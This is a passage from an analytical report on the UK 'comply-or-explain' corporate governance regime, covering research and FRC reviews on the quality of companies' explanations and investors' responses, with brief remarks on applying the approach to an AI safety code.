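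Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009), in *Applying 'comply-or-explain'*, sorted explanations by the argument a company makes. They derived their categories from 708 departures disclosed in the statements of 257 large listed companies in the UK and Germany. Some companies disclosed a departure and said nothing more. Others described an alternative without justifying it. The rest offered a justification, which could be empty or rest on the company's size, structure, industry or recent stock market listing, among other things. Many categories also separate temporary departures from lasting ones. In the published article, *Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle* (2013), they treated the explanations as attempts to make a company's conduct appear legitimate and reduced the list to twelve categories, grouped as deficient, context-specific and principled.

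The most useful addition is the principled group, in which a company objects to the provision itself or to having a code regulate the matter at all. Its argument would therefore apply equally to other companies. By the FRC's standard this is a poor explanation, because it is not based on the company's own circumstances. Seidl and colleagues point out that it also extends the option to explain beyond what the Cadbury Committee envisaged. But it could be the most valuable kind for the people who write the code, since they can learn from it where their standard may be wrong. Principled explanations would probably be common under an AI safety code, because experts still disagree about how to test models.

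Shrives and Brennan reject the idea that a departure needs legitimising, because the Code expressly permits it. They think legitimacy is in question only when the explanation is missing or defective, or when a company passes off a departure as compliance.

In a later paper, *Explanations for corporate governance non-compliance*, Shrives and Brennan classified the rhetorical strategies that companies use to convince readers that they were justified in explaining rather than complying. Their work bears on the FRC's demand that explanations be persuasive. Persuasiveness depends on the writer's skill as well as the soundness of the arrangement, so it is an unreliable guide to whether an explanation is sufficient.

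### Hard cases

Suppose a director resigns without notice and leaves a board with too few independent members. The FRC regards this departure from the Code as unavoidable and says it should be easy to explain. The company needs to give the date, say how the board is coping and estimate when it will fill the post. Some companies that fix the problem before the year ends give no explanation at all, which Shrives and Brennan criticise as misleading because the Code applies for the whole year. A resignation is a good reason only for as long as it reasonably takes to find a successor. If the seat is still empty two years later, the company needs to explain why it hasn't filled it.

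An indefinite departure needs a different defence from a temporary one. Shrives and Brennan objected to the 2012 report's use of "when" a company would return to compliance, which implied that every departure had to end. They argued that a company need never comply if its reason is sound and unlikely to change. The FRC now accepts this, but asks for more detail about these departures. It praised an unnamed company that had decided to keep an executive chair and described the responsibilities, oversight and checks it had put in place to keep the board independent. These safeguards matter more in an indefinite departure because shareholders may have to rely on them for many years.

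Marks & Spencer's three-year extension of Archie Norman's term as chair falls between the two. The cyberattack on the company is a reason few others could give, but shareholders might also want to know why a new chair could not have provided the same stability.

A company may also avoid explaining anything by reading a provision loosely and claiming to comply. The five criteria can't be applied in that case, because there is no explanation to assess. The FRC objects, for example, to a company saying it complied with "all relevant provisions" except where "expressly stated" otherwise, unless a list of the exceptions follows. Without the list, readers have to search the whole annual report for them. The word "relevant" adds to the problem, since the company may have decided privately which provisions count. If a provision is truly ambiguous, the honest course is for the company to claim compliance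 and state its interpretation, so that readers can disagree with it.

The most awkward case is a candid explanation of a bad practice. In 2012 the FRC considered a company that combined the roles of chair and chief executive simply because its board thought this was right. The FRC called this a reason "in a technical sense", but noted that the company must still show how it applied the principle that nobody should have unfettered power. Suppose the board instead writes that its founder holds both posts, dislikes being challenged and does not intend to give up either. This explanation is specific, presumably true and clear that the company plans no end to the arrangement. It meets the listing rule's requirement to give reasons, but the company would struggle to claim that it had applied the principle.

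Shareholders are better off with that statement than with a paragraph about continuity, because they learn the real situation. But few boards would write it. At the December 2011 meetings, company representatives worried that fuller disclosure would bring hostile media coverage and, especially for companies also listed in the United States, lawsuits. Those worries push companies towards bland wording, most strongly when the truth is embarrassing. And if the founder also controls most of the votes, shareholders who object to the frank version can do little except sell their shares.

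## How good companies' explanations have been

A comply-or-explain rule might lead more companies to follow a code, get better explanations from those that don't, or improve how companies are run, but it won't necessarily do all three. In the UK, compliance rose a great deal in the years after the rule was introduced, but researchers and regulators have repeatedly found most explanations poor. Their studies contain much less evidence on whether companies became better governed.

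### UK explanations from 1998 to 2004

The most detailed evidence comes from a London School of Economics study, *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005). It examines how 245 companies reported against the Combined Code, the forerunner of today's UK Corporate Governance Code, between December 1998 and June 2004. All the companies were in the FTSE 350 at the end of 2003. The study leaves out banks and other financial companies because that industry's separate regulations might also affect how boards work.

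They checked each company's annual reports against eight provisions. A company should have different people as chairman and chief executive, and a senior independent non-executive director whom others could go to with concerns. Non-executives should make up at least a third of the board, and most of them should be independent. Executives' contracts should have notice periods of a year or less. The other three provisions dealt with the nomination, remuneration and audit committees.

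Some reports were unavailable and some companies joined the stock market partway through the period, which left 1,286 annual reports. Each report was counted once for each of the eight provisions, giving 10,288 observations. Companies complied in 8,712 of these, or 84.7 per cent. Average compliance rose from 76.7 per cent in 1998 to 91.4 per cent in 2004. The share of companies that departed from at least one provision fell from more than 90 per cent to 44 per cent over the same period.

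Compliance rose most on provisions that were new in the Combined Code. The earlier Cadbury Code had allowed three-year contracts for executives and had no provision for a senior independent director. Compliance with the new one-year limit on contracts rose from 35 to 80 per cent, and compliance with the senior director provision rose from 57 to 92 per cent. This suggests that the code changed what companies did, although the study had no comparison group of similar companies outside the code.

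For the remaining 1,576 departures, the researchers classed an explanation as specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company's own circumstances and as general if it did not. They counted companies that explained nothing separately. They did not judge whether a reason made business sense, which they acknowledge makes their count of good explanations optimistic. Arcot and Bruno had also checked the facts where they could and found some explanations inaccurate.

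GlaxoSmithKline, the drug maker, gave one of the explanations judged good. In 2002 it had to give its executive directors 24 months' notice, twice the recommended maximum. It argued that one-year contracts would make its pay less competitive internationally and weaken the protection of its intellectual property. It listed the contracts' restrictions on departing executives, such as a ban on joining competitors, and said it had considered recent guidance from two investor bodies. The explanation is specific, but a shareholder could still have objected to it. The directors had to give only 12 months' notice, and it isn't obvious why the company needed to promise them twice as long to protect its patents and secrets.

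A good explanation could also be short. BBA, an engineering and aviation group, said in 1998 that it had appointed three new non-executive directors within a year and wanted the board to settle before choosing a senior non-executive director.

Reuters said in 1999 that it had no senior independent director because it considered one "to be unnecessary at present". Rentokil Initial said that long contracts for its executives were in the company's best interests. The supermarket chain Morrison disclosed in 2004 that it had no non-executive directors and no audit committee. It said its directors were "mindful of the provisions of the Combined Code in this regard" and regularly reviewed the situation. Morrison described what it did instead, but it never said why it had no non-executives.

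Companies gave no explanation for about 17 per cent of departures, even though the rules required one. For most provisions, they gave a specific explanation for only about a fifth of departures. The share was 14 per cent for nomination committees and more than 40 per cent for the senior independent director. For a typical provision, about six in ten departures came with only a general explanation.

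*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the version published in a law and economics journal, again reported that compliance was rising and that companies often gave standard explanations.

### Why the average explanation improved

From 2001, a growing share of explanations were specific. Arcot and colleagues thought the end of the technology boom and the collapse of the American companies Enron and WorldCom might have pressed boards to explain themselves better. But when they followed individual companies over time, they found little sign of learning. Most companies kept the same explanation year after year until they switched to full compliance.

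The average quality of explanations improved largely because companies with poor explanations switched to complying sooner, which left many of the worst explainers with nothing to explain. Anyone looking only at the average would have wrongly concluded that companies were getting better at explaining.

Companies also made little use of the code's flexibility when their circumstances changed. The researchers found only one company in the whole sample that stopped complying with a provision and gave a specific, verifiable reason that was more than temporary. Most companies that stopped complying gave no explanation. They may have had no good reason, or they may have seen no point in publishing one because shareholders paid so little attention. Either would count against the rule's defenders, who argue that companies need room to adapt and will tell investors how they have used it.

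Morrison's later history fits the view that shareholders cared more about results than about explanations. The company departed from six of the eight provisions for years, with poor explanations or none, and shareholders apparently did not object while it performed well. In 2004 it took over a rival, Safeway, and that July it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Three more followed. By July 2005 its shares had lagged the FTSE 100 by nearly 40 per cent. Under pressure from shareholders, Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. These shareholders wanted non-executive directors, and a better explanation for having none would hardly have satisfied them. Morrison is only one company, though, and nobody can say whether non-executives would have prevented the trouble with Safeway.

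### Explanations and share returns

The researchers also tested whether companies that explained themselves well were better investments. They compared a portfolio of companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations with a portfolio of companies that departed from the code and gave a general explanation or none. The first portfolio returned 5 per cent a year more on average. When they adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value, which are common ways of allowing for risk, the difference exceeded 12 per cent a year and was statistically significant.

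Compliance by itself made no significant difference to returns. Companies that departed from the code but gave specific explanations had returns similar to those that complied. Arcot and colleagues concluded that a poor explanation can be a sign of poor governance, and that investors had not fully noticed this. If they had, they would have sold shares in the companies that explained poorly and bought shares in the others until most of the gap in returns disappeared.

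This is the study's most striking result but also its least secure. The researchers did not control for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, although they thought it was likely to differ significantly between the groups. The gap more than doubled when they adjusted for risk, so it may depend heavily on the method. The choice of companies could also have distorted the result, because the sample was based on the FTSE 350 at the end of 2003 and leaves out companies that had failed or shrunk by then. An investor in 1999 could not have known which companies would be in the index four years later.

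The gap, if it is real, may exist because well-run companies write better explanations, not because better explanations raise returns. In that case, a badly run company would not raise its returns by hiring a better writer. If many such companies hired better writers, explanations would become less useful to investors as a sign of which companies to avoid.

### Which provisions needed flexibility

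Arcot and colleagues proposed making some provisions compulsory. They reasoned that letting companies depart from a provision is useful when they have good reasons to do so and does harm when they don't. For each provision, they divided the number of specific explanations by the number of unexplained departures.

On this measure, flexibility was least useful for the provisions on the minimum share of non-executives, the majority of independent non-executives and the membership of the remuneration committee. For each of these, companies that didn't comply more often gave no explanation than a specific one. Compliance with the two provisions on non-executives had reached 98 and 95 per cent, so the researchers thought little would be lost by making them compulsory. Flexibility looked much more useful for the provisions on the senior independent director and the audit committee, where specific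 explanations clearly outnumbered missing ones.

By contrast, the UK's 2003 revision of the Combined Code had just made the provisions on non-executive directors stricter while leaving companies free to depart from them.

The ratio is a rough guide, as the researchers accepted. Some companies may have had good reasons that they did not publish, and some explanations that counted as specific may have been poor. A compulsory rule could also keep some of the flexibility, for example through a grace period for a company whose director resigns unexpectedly, or a list of exempt circumstances. The last 2 to 5 per cent of companies may be the ones a provision suits least, but most of them did not explain why in the several years they had to do so.

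The same calculation could help identify which provisions of an AI safety code to make binding, but only after developers had reported against the code for several years. The natural candidates would be provisions that nearly every developer followed and the rest ignored without giving reasons. But there are so few frontier developers that a single unusual company could change the result.

### The European study of 2009

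The research firm RiskMetrics led a similar exercise across Europe for the European Commission, which resulted in the *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance in the Member States* (2009). According to a summary by GUBERNA, the Belgian directors' institute, the study covered 270 listed companies from 18 member states and included one survey of directors' institutes and business associations and another of shareholders.

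*The EU corporate governance framework* (2011), a European Commission consultation paper, reports that companies did not explain themselves sufficiently in over 60 per cent of departures. They either announced the departure without explaining it or gave only a general or limited explanation.

This result is not comparable with the UK result of about one in five, though it looks better. The studies covered different years and codes, and each team used its own standard for a good explanation. The European sample also averaged 15 companies per country, too few to show much about any single member state.

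Most companies and investors nonetheless said in surveys that comply-or-explain was appropriate. Companies have an obvious reason to like it, since they keep control of their own arrangements. It is harder to see why investors supported it when the explanations were so poor, unless many of them valued the compliance it encouraged more than the information it was meant to produce.

The Commission thought many companies misunderstood what kind of explanation the rule required. It saw explanations slowly improving in many countries, thanks partly to the educational work of regulators and stock exchanges, and believed more precise requirements would help. It also suggested letting regulators or stock exchanges check whether explanations were informative and make companies complete those that were not. They could publish their findings and perhaps impose formal sanctions in the most serious cases,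 as Spain already did, but would not judge companies' business decisions.

UK experience suggests that misunderstanding is only part of the problem. In 2012 and again in early 2021, the FRC set out what a good explanation should contain. In its review the following year, it still considered hardly any explanations good.

The two studies show that a legal duty to explain can exist for years without producing good explanations, at least when nobody has the job of rejecting bad ones. UK companies in the LSE study already had to explain departures under the listing rules, yet they gave no explanation for one in six of them. EU law had also required listed companies to report on a comply-or-explain basis since a directive of 2006, although the national laws putting it into effect were still fairly new when RiskMetrics did its work. Neither study compared similar companies with and without a legal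 duty, so neither can show how much difference the duty made.

### The FRC's annual reviews

The FRC has reviewed reporting against the UK Code every year since 2020, each time using a sample of 100 companies of different sizes. The number that disclosed at least one departure has risen, fallen sharply and risen again.

| Year of review | Companies disclosing a departure, out of 100 | FRC's view of the explanations |
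|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 42 | Disappointing |
| 2021 | 64 | No significant improvement; most boilerplate or unsupported |
| 2022 | 73 | Only four of good quality |
| 2023 | 63 | Slight improvement |
| 2024 | 28 | Often vague, without a clear rationale |
| 2025 | 25 | Increasingly clear and specific, but some still narrow |
| 2026 | 39 | Inconsistent; still in need of improvement |

These numbers are weak evidence of how companies behaved unless one also knows how many departures the companies left out. In 2020, 58 companies claimed full compliance, but according to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2022), most of them had departed from one or more provisions without disclosing it. At least 72 companies therefore departed from a provision that year, not 42.

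Many of the hidden departures concerned pensions. Under Provision 38 of the 2018 Code, companies should align executives' pension contributions with those of the rest of the workforce, but many executives had older contracts that promised them much more. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021) reported that 27 companies had declared a departure from this provision, or 43 per cent of those whose pensions were not yet aligned. The year before, only 11 companies had done so, or 16 per cent of those not aligned at the time.

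By these percentages, about 69 companies had unaligned pensions in the first sample and about 63 in the second. The number of companies departing from the provision fell slightly, while the number admitting it more than doubled. The comparison is approximate because the FRC drew different companies each year, but the direction is clear. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2023) found that 36 of the 47 companies departing from the provision, more than three-quarters, declared it.

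In 2020, the FRC complained about companies that hid departures, and it then issued guidance. Companies responded by disclosing more, so much of the rise in disclosed departures up to 2022 came from companies being more honest. Their explanations hardly improved. In the 2022 review, 73 companies disclosed at least one departure, many of them more than one, and the FRC considered only four of the explanations good.

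It chose an explanation from the insurer Admiral as an example for others. Admiral's chair, Annette Court, had passed nine years on the board in March 2021. The company explained that David Stevens, one of its founders, had stepped down as chief executive in December 2020, that his successor had started in January 2021, and that the board wanted continuity during the change. Court would stay until March 2024 at the latest. The board judged the risk to her independence to be low and named the director who would monitor it. Readers learned what had changed at the company and when the arrangement would end, though a sceptic might say that a board will always consider such a risk low.

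### Why the count fell

Disclosed departures fell from 63 in the 2023 review to 28 in the next one. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes the fall mainly to pensions, as old contracts ended and companies brought executives' pensions into line with the workforce's. Of the 36 companies that had declared a pension departure in the 2023 review, 31 said they had complied by the end of 2022 or would during 2023. In the 2025 review, only three companies still had a pension departure to explain.

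Better compliance with one provision could have such a large effect because many companies departed from only one. In the 2023 review, this was true of 33 of the 63 companies with a departure. Any company whose only departure concerned pensions would drop out of the count once it aligned them. The FRC also saw better compliance with the nine-year limit on chairs and with provisions on the make-up of boards and their committees.

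The pension provision changed what companies did, but explanations seem to have contributed little to this. In 2021 the FRC found that most companies departing from the provision gave no effective explanation. It assumed that the usual reason was an existing contract, which was a good reason and could have been given in a sentence or two. The FRC wrote a model explanation about an imaginary chief executive whose contract entitled them to a pension worth 25 per cent of salary when the workforce received 10 per cent. In the example, the company had agreed with the executive to reduce the figure in yearly steps and would comply fully by January 2023.

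The LSE researchers' proposed ratio assumes that an unexplained departure probably had no good reason behind it. The pension cases suggest that companies with a sound reason sometimes don't bother to publish it, which is a problem for the proposal as well as for the companies.

### Departures that companies did not disclose

The FRC has found undisclosed departures from at least ten provisions, including those on the independence of the chair, the audit committee and how a board should respond to a large shareholder vote against it. In the 2022 review, at least four companies had kept a chair for more than nine years without declaring the departure. Undisclosed departures were much rarer in the 2024 review than in the year before, but some remained. The FRC warned in its March 2026 guidance that such omissions make readers wonder what else in an annual report is wrong.

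Some of these companies may have misread the Code. Of the 11 that failed to declare a pension departure in the 2023 review, seven pointed out that one executive director's contributions were already aligned, and may have thought this was enough. All 11 gave a date by which they would align the rest. They wrongly claimed to comply, but they published too much about the gap to have been trying hard to hide it.

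The FRC could catch these cases because annual reports show what pension contributions each director receives and when the chair joined the board. The same method would work much less well for many AI safety practices. If a developer claimed to have given outside evaluators the recommended twenty business days with a model, a reader of its report could not check the claim unless the developer or the evaluators also published the dates.

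The FRC's figures for undisclosed departures are a minimum, since a board that falsely claimed to have held a discussion would probably go undetected.

### What the latest figures mean

In November 2025 the FRC announced that companies were increasingly giving clear, meaningful explanations suited to their circumstances. The FRC review published that month was more mixed, calling some explanations highly transparent but others narrow and unclear. It also said that a minority of the eight companies that had departed from the provision on external board reviews gave minimal detail. A year later the FRC called the quality of explanations inconsistent.

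These findings don't establish that explanations improved and then declined. Apart from its count of four good explanations in 2022, the FRC has mostly described quality in general terms, with no published score for comparing years. It also writes the Code and has long defended its flexibility, so it has some interest in finding that companies use it well. Its repeated criticism of explanations is therefore more believable than its occasional praise.

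The rise from 25 to 39 companies with a departure is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of 100. The drop from 28 to 25 the year before could easily have been chance. But the 2026 review was the first to assess reporting against the 2024 Code. The FRC also noted slightly more departures among small companies, and the LSE study had likewise found higher compliance among the largest companies, the FTSE 100. If the 2026 sample contained more small companies than before, that would account for part of the rise.

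More departures might be a good sign, because the FRC believes that some companies declare full compliance when another arrangement would suit them better. It thinks they do this because companies, investors and advisers have come to view departures with suspicion, and that the result is boilerplate that reveals little about how a company is governed. If the FRC is right, some of the 75 companies that reported no departure in 2025 were following provisions that did not suit them. The FRC has not said how many, and it would be hard to find out, because a company that complies against its own judgement has no duty to say so.

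A count of departures also doesn't distinguish those that matter from those that don't. A company that loses an audit committee member for two months adds one to the total, as does a company whose founder is both chair and chief executive. In the 2025 review, nine companies departed from the provision on audit committees, most of them temporarily, often because of changes on the board.

The reviews are weakest as evidence of how companies are governed, because the FRC reads what companies publish and does not observe their board meetings. In 2026 it found that reports too often described what a board had reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what had changed as a result. Shareholders can learn from such a report that the audit committee met and had the right members, but not whether it ever stopped the company from making a mistake.

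## Whether investors act on explanations

The market sanction works only if investors read a company's explanation, judge whether its reasons are good enough, and can penalise the company if they are not. It is hard to tell from voting figures alone whether any of these conditions is met. Marks & Spencer's shareholders may have cast 97.57 per cent of votes for Archie Norman because they had read the board's reasons and agreed with them, or because they liked the company's results and had not read the reasons at all.

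### Who reads the explanations

UK codes have long told investors to assess companies' explanations. *The Combined Code* (2006) asked institutional shareholders, such as pension funds and insurers, to consider explanations carefully and make a reasoned judgement in each case. If they did not accept a company's position, they were to tell the company, in writing where appropriate, and be ready to discuss it. But the listing rules bound only the companies, so a fund could ignore every explanation without breaking any rule.

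Ignoring explanations often makes financial sense for investors. Suppose a fund owns 1 per cent of a company and spends £10,000 of staff time persuading it to drop an unsuitable board arrangement, which adds £500,000 to the company's value. The fund's share of the gain is £5,000, so it loses £5,000 overall, while the other shareholders gain £495,000 without spending anything. Keay accepts that shareholders may feel their holdings are too small to justify monitoring.

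The ownership of UK shares has also changed. *From principles to prosperity*, a paper from the Institute of Directors (IoD), reports that UK insurers and pension funds owned 52 per cent of the market in 1990 and just over 4 per cent in 2020. Index funds, which hold every company in an index, have limited resources for talking to each one. The IoD also complains that many investors follow proxy advisers blindly. The IoD represents directors, so it might be expected to side with companies, but the change in ownership is not in dispute.

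Some large investors pay attention to how boards are run. The University of Hong Kong's *The Power of Explaining Your No* (2024) describes a study of nearly 800,000 written reasons that 273 institutional investors, managing more than $37 trillion, gave for their votes. The university calls these published reasons a surprisingly effective way to get companies to change. However, the study covers investors' explanations, not companies'. A fund can vote against a chair because he has served eleven years, and say so publicly, without having read the board's reasons for keeping him.

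### How a voting policy becomes a rule

Proxy advisers recommend votes at many shareholder meetings, most of them in the same few months, so they write their policies in advance. Suppose one adviser's policy is to oppose any chair who has served more than nine years unless the circumstances are exceptional. An analyst can check the chair's start date in a minute, but deciding whether the circumstances are exceptional takes longer and may lead to an argument with the company, so the analyst will usually recommend voting against the chair. Some of the adviser's clients then follow the recommendation without looking at the case.

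A board that expects to lose a fifth of the vote this way may decide that finding a new chair is easier. Everyone in this example has acted reasonably, but no one has weighed the company's reasons for keeping the old chair. Although the Code still allows the company to do so, the nine-year limit has become close to compulsory in practice.

Writing for Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the largest proxy advisers, Inchley says in *The FRC's annual review of UK corporate governance reporting* that companies can have good reasons for unusual arrangements, and that ISS often bases its UK recommendations on the "cogency and quality" of the explanation. There may still be many cases in which it does not. A fair test of the claim would compare ISS's recommendations on companies that departed from the same provision but gave better or worse explanations.

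The FRC evidently thinks that shareholders and proxy advisers give explanations too little weight. In its March 2026 guidance, it asked them not to prefer full compliance for its own sake, and to consider whether a company's alternative suits the company better. It also encouraged them to build flexibility into their voting policies and to view departures positively, especially where the explanation is transparent and informative.

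This is only encouragement, and advisers will find it hard to follow, since the FRC itself still finds many explanations poor. An adviser given one sentence about continuity has nothing to weigh and will fall back on its policy. A board that expects this has little reason to write a second sentence. Better explanations would give advisers more reason to consider them with an open mind, and vice versa, but neither side gains much by going first.

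### How investors judge what they read

In 2008 Marks & Spencer combined the roles of chairman and chief executive, contrary to the Combined Code. The head of Legal & General Investment Management, a significant shareholder, said the company should not be explaining its non-compliance: "They should be complying." Reddy's *Thinking Outside the Box* cites this as an example of "comply or breach", a term used by Coombes and Wong in the *McKinsey Quarterly* in 2004. Investors of this kind treat the Code as fixed rules and won't consider a company's reasons for departing from it.

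Some companies felt pressure to comply rather than explain. In its 2002 annual report, the publisher Pearson said it had been satisfied with its existing practice, under which the chairman had to share any shareholder's complaint with the other directors. It would nevertheless appoint a senior independent director, because it recognised "the appetite to formalise these processes". Arcot (2007), in *Essays in Corporate Finance*, gives this as one of many examples of such pressure.

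The Code's growing detail made box-ticking easier. A hurried investor can tick off a specific provision, such as a minimum number of independent directors, more easily than a broad aim, such as an effective board. Cadbury's code had 19 recommendations. By 2016 its successor had 18 principles, 55 provisions and 27 paragraphs of supporting principles. In 2009 the legal scholar Marc Moore criticised both the Code's growth and box-ticking by institutions.

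Reddy reports that the proportion of FTSE 350 companies complying with every provision of the Code rose from 50 per cent in 2011 to 66 per cent in 2017, and the proportion complying with all but one or two rose from 80 to 95 per cent. Investors pushing companies to tick boxes could explain the rise, but so could companies coming to agree with the Code. The 2018 Code was shorter, and Reddy proposed going further by relying on principles alone. That would leave investors with fewer boxes to tick, but would also make it harder for them to see what a company had chosen not to do, as under South Africa's King IV.

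Other investors seem to have been too lenient. In *'Comply or Explain'*, MacNeil and Li (2006) studied the explanations and share performance of "serial non-compliers", FTSE 100 companies with an established record of departing from the Combined Code. They asked whether good financial performance lets a company keep governance arrangements that investors would otherwise oppose, whereas most researchers ask whether governance affects performance.

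One study found a prima facie link between share price performance and investors' tolerance of non-compliance. Investors appeared to rely on the share price instead of doing the harder work of comparing the Code's provisions with the company's alternatives. Morrison fits this pattern well, since its shareholders demanded non-executive directors only after its profits fell.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. MacNeil and Li chose companies that had departed from the Code for years, which left out any that investors had quickly forced to comply. This would make investors look more tolerant than they were. A rising share price is some evidence that a company's current governance is not doing much harm, but it is weak evidence about future harm. Reddy uses "comply or perform" to describe shareholders who ignore a company's governance while it does well, then punish the board for departing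 from the Code when results worsen. By then the Code can no longer help them prevent the trouble.

"Comply or breach" and "comply or perform" describe opposite mistakes by investors. If a company departs from the Code for good reasons, a strict investor may object immediately, or one who has just lost money may object three years later. Boards can avoid both objections by complying, even with a provision that suits the company badly.

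### Whether the market rewards a good explanation

If investors judged explanations well, share prices would already reflect how good each company's reasons were. Sridhar Arcot and Valentina Bruno tested this using the 245 companies from the London School of Economics study. They scored each company for every year, giving up to five points for each of eight provisions. A company earned all five by complying with the provision or by giving a detailed explanation, based on its own circumstances, for departing from it. Vaguer explanations earned fewer points, and departing without an explanation earned none.

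Companies complied fully in 417 of the 1,282 usable annual reports and departed from at least one provision in the other 865. They gave a detailed, specific reason for every departure in only 55 of those 865.

Arcot and Bruno then compared these scores with each company's return on assets (operating profit as a share of assets) the following year, relative to its industry's median. Whether a company complied fully made no significant difference. But the companies behind the 55 reports had returns 2.6 percentage points higher than all the others, after adjustments for size, growth prospects, debt and current profitability. Those that left at least one departure unexplained, or gave an uninformative reason for it, had returns 1.3 points lower than the rest.

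This result gives comply-or-explain some support, though not firm support. It suggests that companies with good reasons to depart from the Code do well by departing, but when Arcot and Bruno compared the 55 directly with the other companies that had departed, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual levels (p = 0.13). Well-run companies may also simply explain themselves better, which could account for this result as it could for the share returns in the earlier study.

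Arcot and Bruno said that they were establishing a relationship, not a cause. They found that past profits did not predict a company's governance score, but they could not rule out that companies change their governance when they expect bad results.

The same problem affects Arcot and Bruno's finding that companies that moved to full compliance during the period performed worse than those that had always complied. They took this as a reason to put less pressure on companies to comply. But if MacNeil and Li are right, investors put the most pressure on companies that are already struggling. In that case, poor performance would have led to compliance, not the other way round.

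The share price results are more direct evidence of whether investors read explanations. From July 1999 to June 2005, fully compliant companies had similar returns to the rest, after allowing for risk and momentum. Companies that had given a specific reason for every departure outperformed fully compliant ones by 1.33 per cent a month, or about 17 per cent a year. Arcot and Bruno concluded that investors looked at whether companies complied and gave too little weight to their reasons for not complying.

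A gap of 17 per cent a year is implausibly large, given that investors could have found the information behind it in any annual report. The group with higher returns had only 55 reports over the whole period, or fewer than ten companies in an average year, so two or three successful shares could account for much of the gap. When Arcot and Bruno divided the whole sample into high and low scorers, they found no significant difference in returns. This result also makes the 12 per cent gap in the earlier study harder to rely on, although the two groupings were not identical.

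#### Canada and Germany

Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a "Comply or Explain" Governance Disclosure Regime*, gave good explanations even more credit. They scored Canadian companies on 47 recommended practices. A company received one point for following a practice, two for explaining how an alternative achieved the same aim, and none for departing from the practice without explanation. They reasoned that a company would take the trouble to design and defend its own arrangement only if the benefits were substantial.

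Fewer than 7 per cent of the companies had adopted all 47 practices, while about 45 per cent had adopted between 42 and 46. The recommendation they most often explained not adopting was the one for an independent chair. Luo and Salterio suggest that Canada has too few qualified directors, which would be a sound reason for many companies to depart from the same provision.

Companies with higher scores had a clearly higher Tobin's Q, which compares what investors will pay for a company with the value of its assets. Their return on shareholders' equity was only slightly better. These links weakened or disappeared when Luo and Salterio used more conventional scores, which either treated adopting a practice as better than explaining an alternative or counted every departure as non-compliance. The result therefore depends on giving extra credit for a well-explained alternative. Their theory predicts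 this, but a reader who doubts the two-point score has little reason to accept the result.

The study covered about 650 companies in a single year, 2006. Ali (2024) points out in *Real Effects of the German Corporate Governance Code* that the study did not control for the possibility that performance affects governance or that something else affects both. Canadian companies were also expected to explain how they would achieve the aim behind a practice, which the UK listing rules do not require. And a high Tobin's Q does not show that anyone read the explanations, because investors will pay more for a well-run company even if they have never opened its governance report.

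More recent German evidence suggests the opposite. Ali graded explanations given from 2015 to 2018 by companies listed on Germany's main market. The grades ranged from generic statements to detailed, company-specific reasons, and Ali combined them with compliance in an index. Companies that scored higher had lower Tobin's Q and returns on equity. Among large companies, both specific and generic explanations were associated with worse performance. Small companies, which should gain most from flexibility, performed worse if they complied only partly or chose an alternative practice.

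Ali suggests that the market may simply prefer compliance to any explanation. Companies in difficulty may also have more to explain. A company that has just lost its chief executive and two directors will probably report several departures from the code, perhaps with excellent reasons, and its shares will be down because of the difficulty. This objection is the reverse of the one to the British and Canadian results, and it is no easier to dismiss.

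Ali describes another German study, in which Mahr, Nowak and Rott (2016) asked foreign institutional investors to sort companies' explanations by the kind of reason given. The investors considered only a fraction of the explanations reasonable. Yet over three years from the German code's introduction in 2002, neither the level of compliance nor changes in it had any effect on share prices. These investors could tell good explanations from bad ones when asked, but there was no sign of such judgements in the market.

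Ali's review of 24 studies of comply-or-explain found mixed results across countries, periods and measures. The studies do not establish that writing better explanations makes a company more profitable or more valuable. The British result is some evidence that companies can depart from a code without harming their shareholders, but it is not evidence that shareholders are good at identifying those companies.

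### What an unhappy investor can do

An investor who rejects a company's explanation has several options, none of them easy. It can sell its shares, but Keay notes that a large holder may be unable to do so because of its investment policy or contracts, or may take a heavy loss by selling a big block at once. An index fund has to keep the shares while the company is in the index. An investor can also vote against directors, but unless its stake is substantial, it needs to persuade other shareholders to join it. It can try to sue the directors on the company's behalf, but it needs a court's permission to continue, which is not easy to get.

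Large investors who act together can still get results. Morrison's shareholders, for example, obtained five non-executive directors within a year. So shareholders can penalize a company with many owners, but usually none is willing to do so over a poor explanation when profits are good.

At a company with a controlling shareholder, other investors lack the power to remove a director whom that shareholder supports. Suppose a founder holds 55 per cent of the votes and is both chair and chief executive. She will be re-elected even if every other investor votes against her. The 45 per cent vote against her would exceed the 20 per cent at which the Code asks a company to consult its shareholders and publish an update, so the objectors would receive another explanation. If she holds more than 80 per cent of the votes, the other investors cannot reach that threshold.

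A founder can control a company with much less than half the shares. With 40 per cent of the votes, she wins on her own whenever turnout is below 80 per cent. At 70 per cent turnout, for example, she casts 57 per cent of the votes.

In December 2016, James Murdoch was both chairman of the British broadcaster Sky and chief executive of Fox, Sky's largest shareholder, which was bidding to buy the rest of the company. This was a conflict of interest, because Sky's other shareholders needed a board that would press Fox for the highest price. In *Companies like Sky are badly governed because their investors allow it*, the journalist James Moore (2016) wrote that the comply-or-explain system, which permitted this arrangement, was badly flawed. He also blamed some of Britain's biggest fund managers for allowing it.

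Investors in a controlled company usually know about the controlling shareholder when they buy, and may pay less for the shares because of it. If they do, the founder bears some of the cost when she first sells shares. But that discount reflects what investors feared at the time. It gives her no reason to explain a later departure from the code properly, because she doesn't need other shareholders' votes. The same would be true of an AI developer whose founders controlled the votes.

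### The case for a regulator

The evidence on investors strengthens the case for the public assessor whose merits Keay weighed. A regulator could read each explanation once on behalf of all shareholders, so no fund would have to spend £10,000 to earn £5,000. It would have no reason to be lenient with a company because its shares were rising. It could also act where a founder had enough votes to ignore other shareholders.

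A regulator might still make matters worse by adding to the pressure on boards to comply rather than explain. If boards already comply to avoid an argument with a proxy adviser, they would have more reason to do so if the argument would be with an official who could penalise them. The FRC opposed giving regulators such a role when the European Commission raised the idea in 2011. Keay discusses softening this pressure with an enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and uses penalties only if persuasion fails. The FRC already tries persuasion through its letters to companies, but there are very few stronger measures to follow them.

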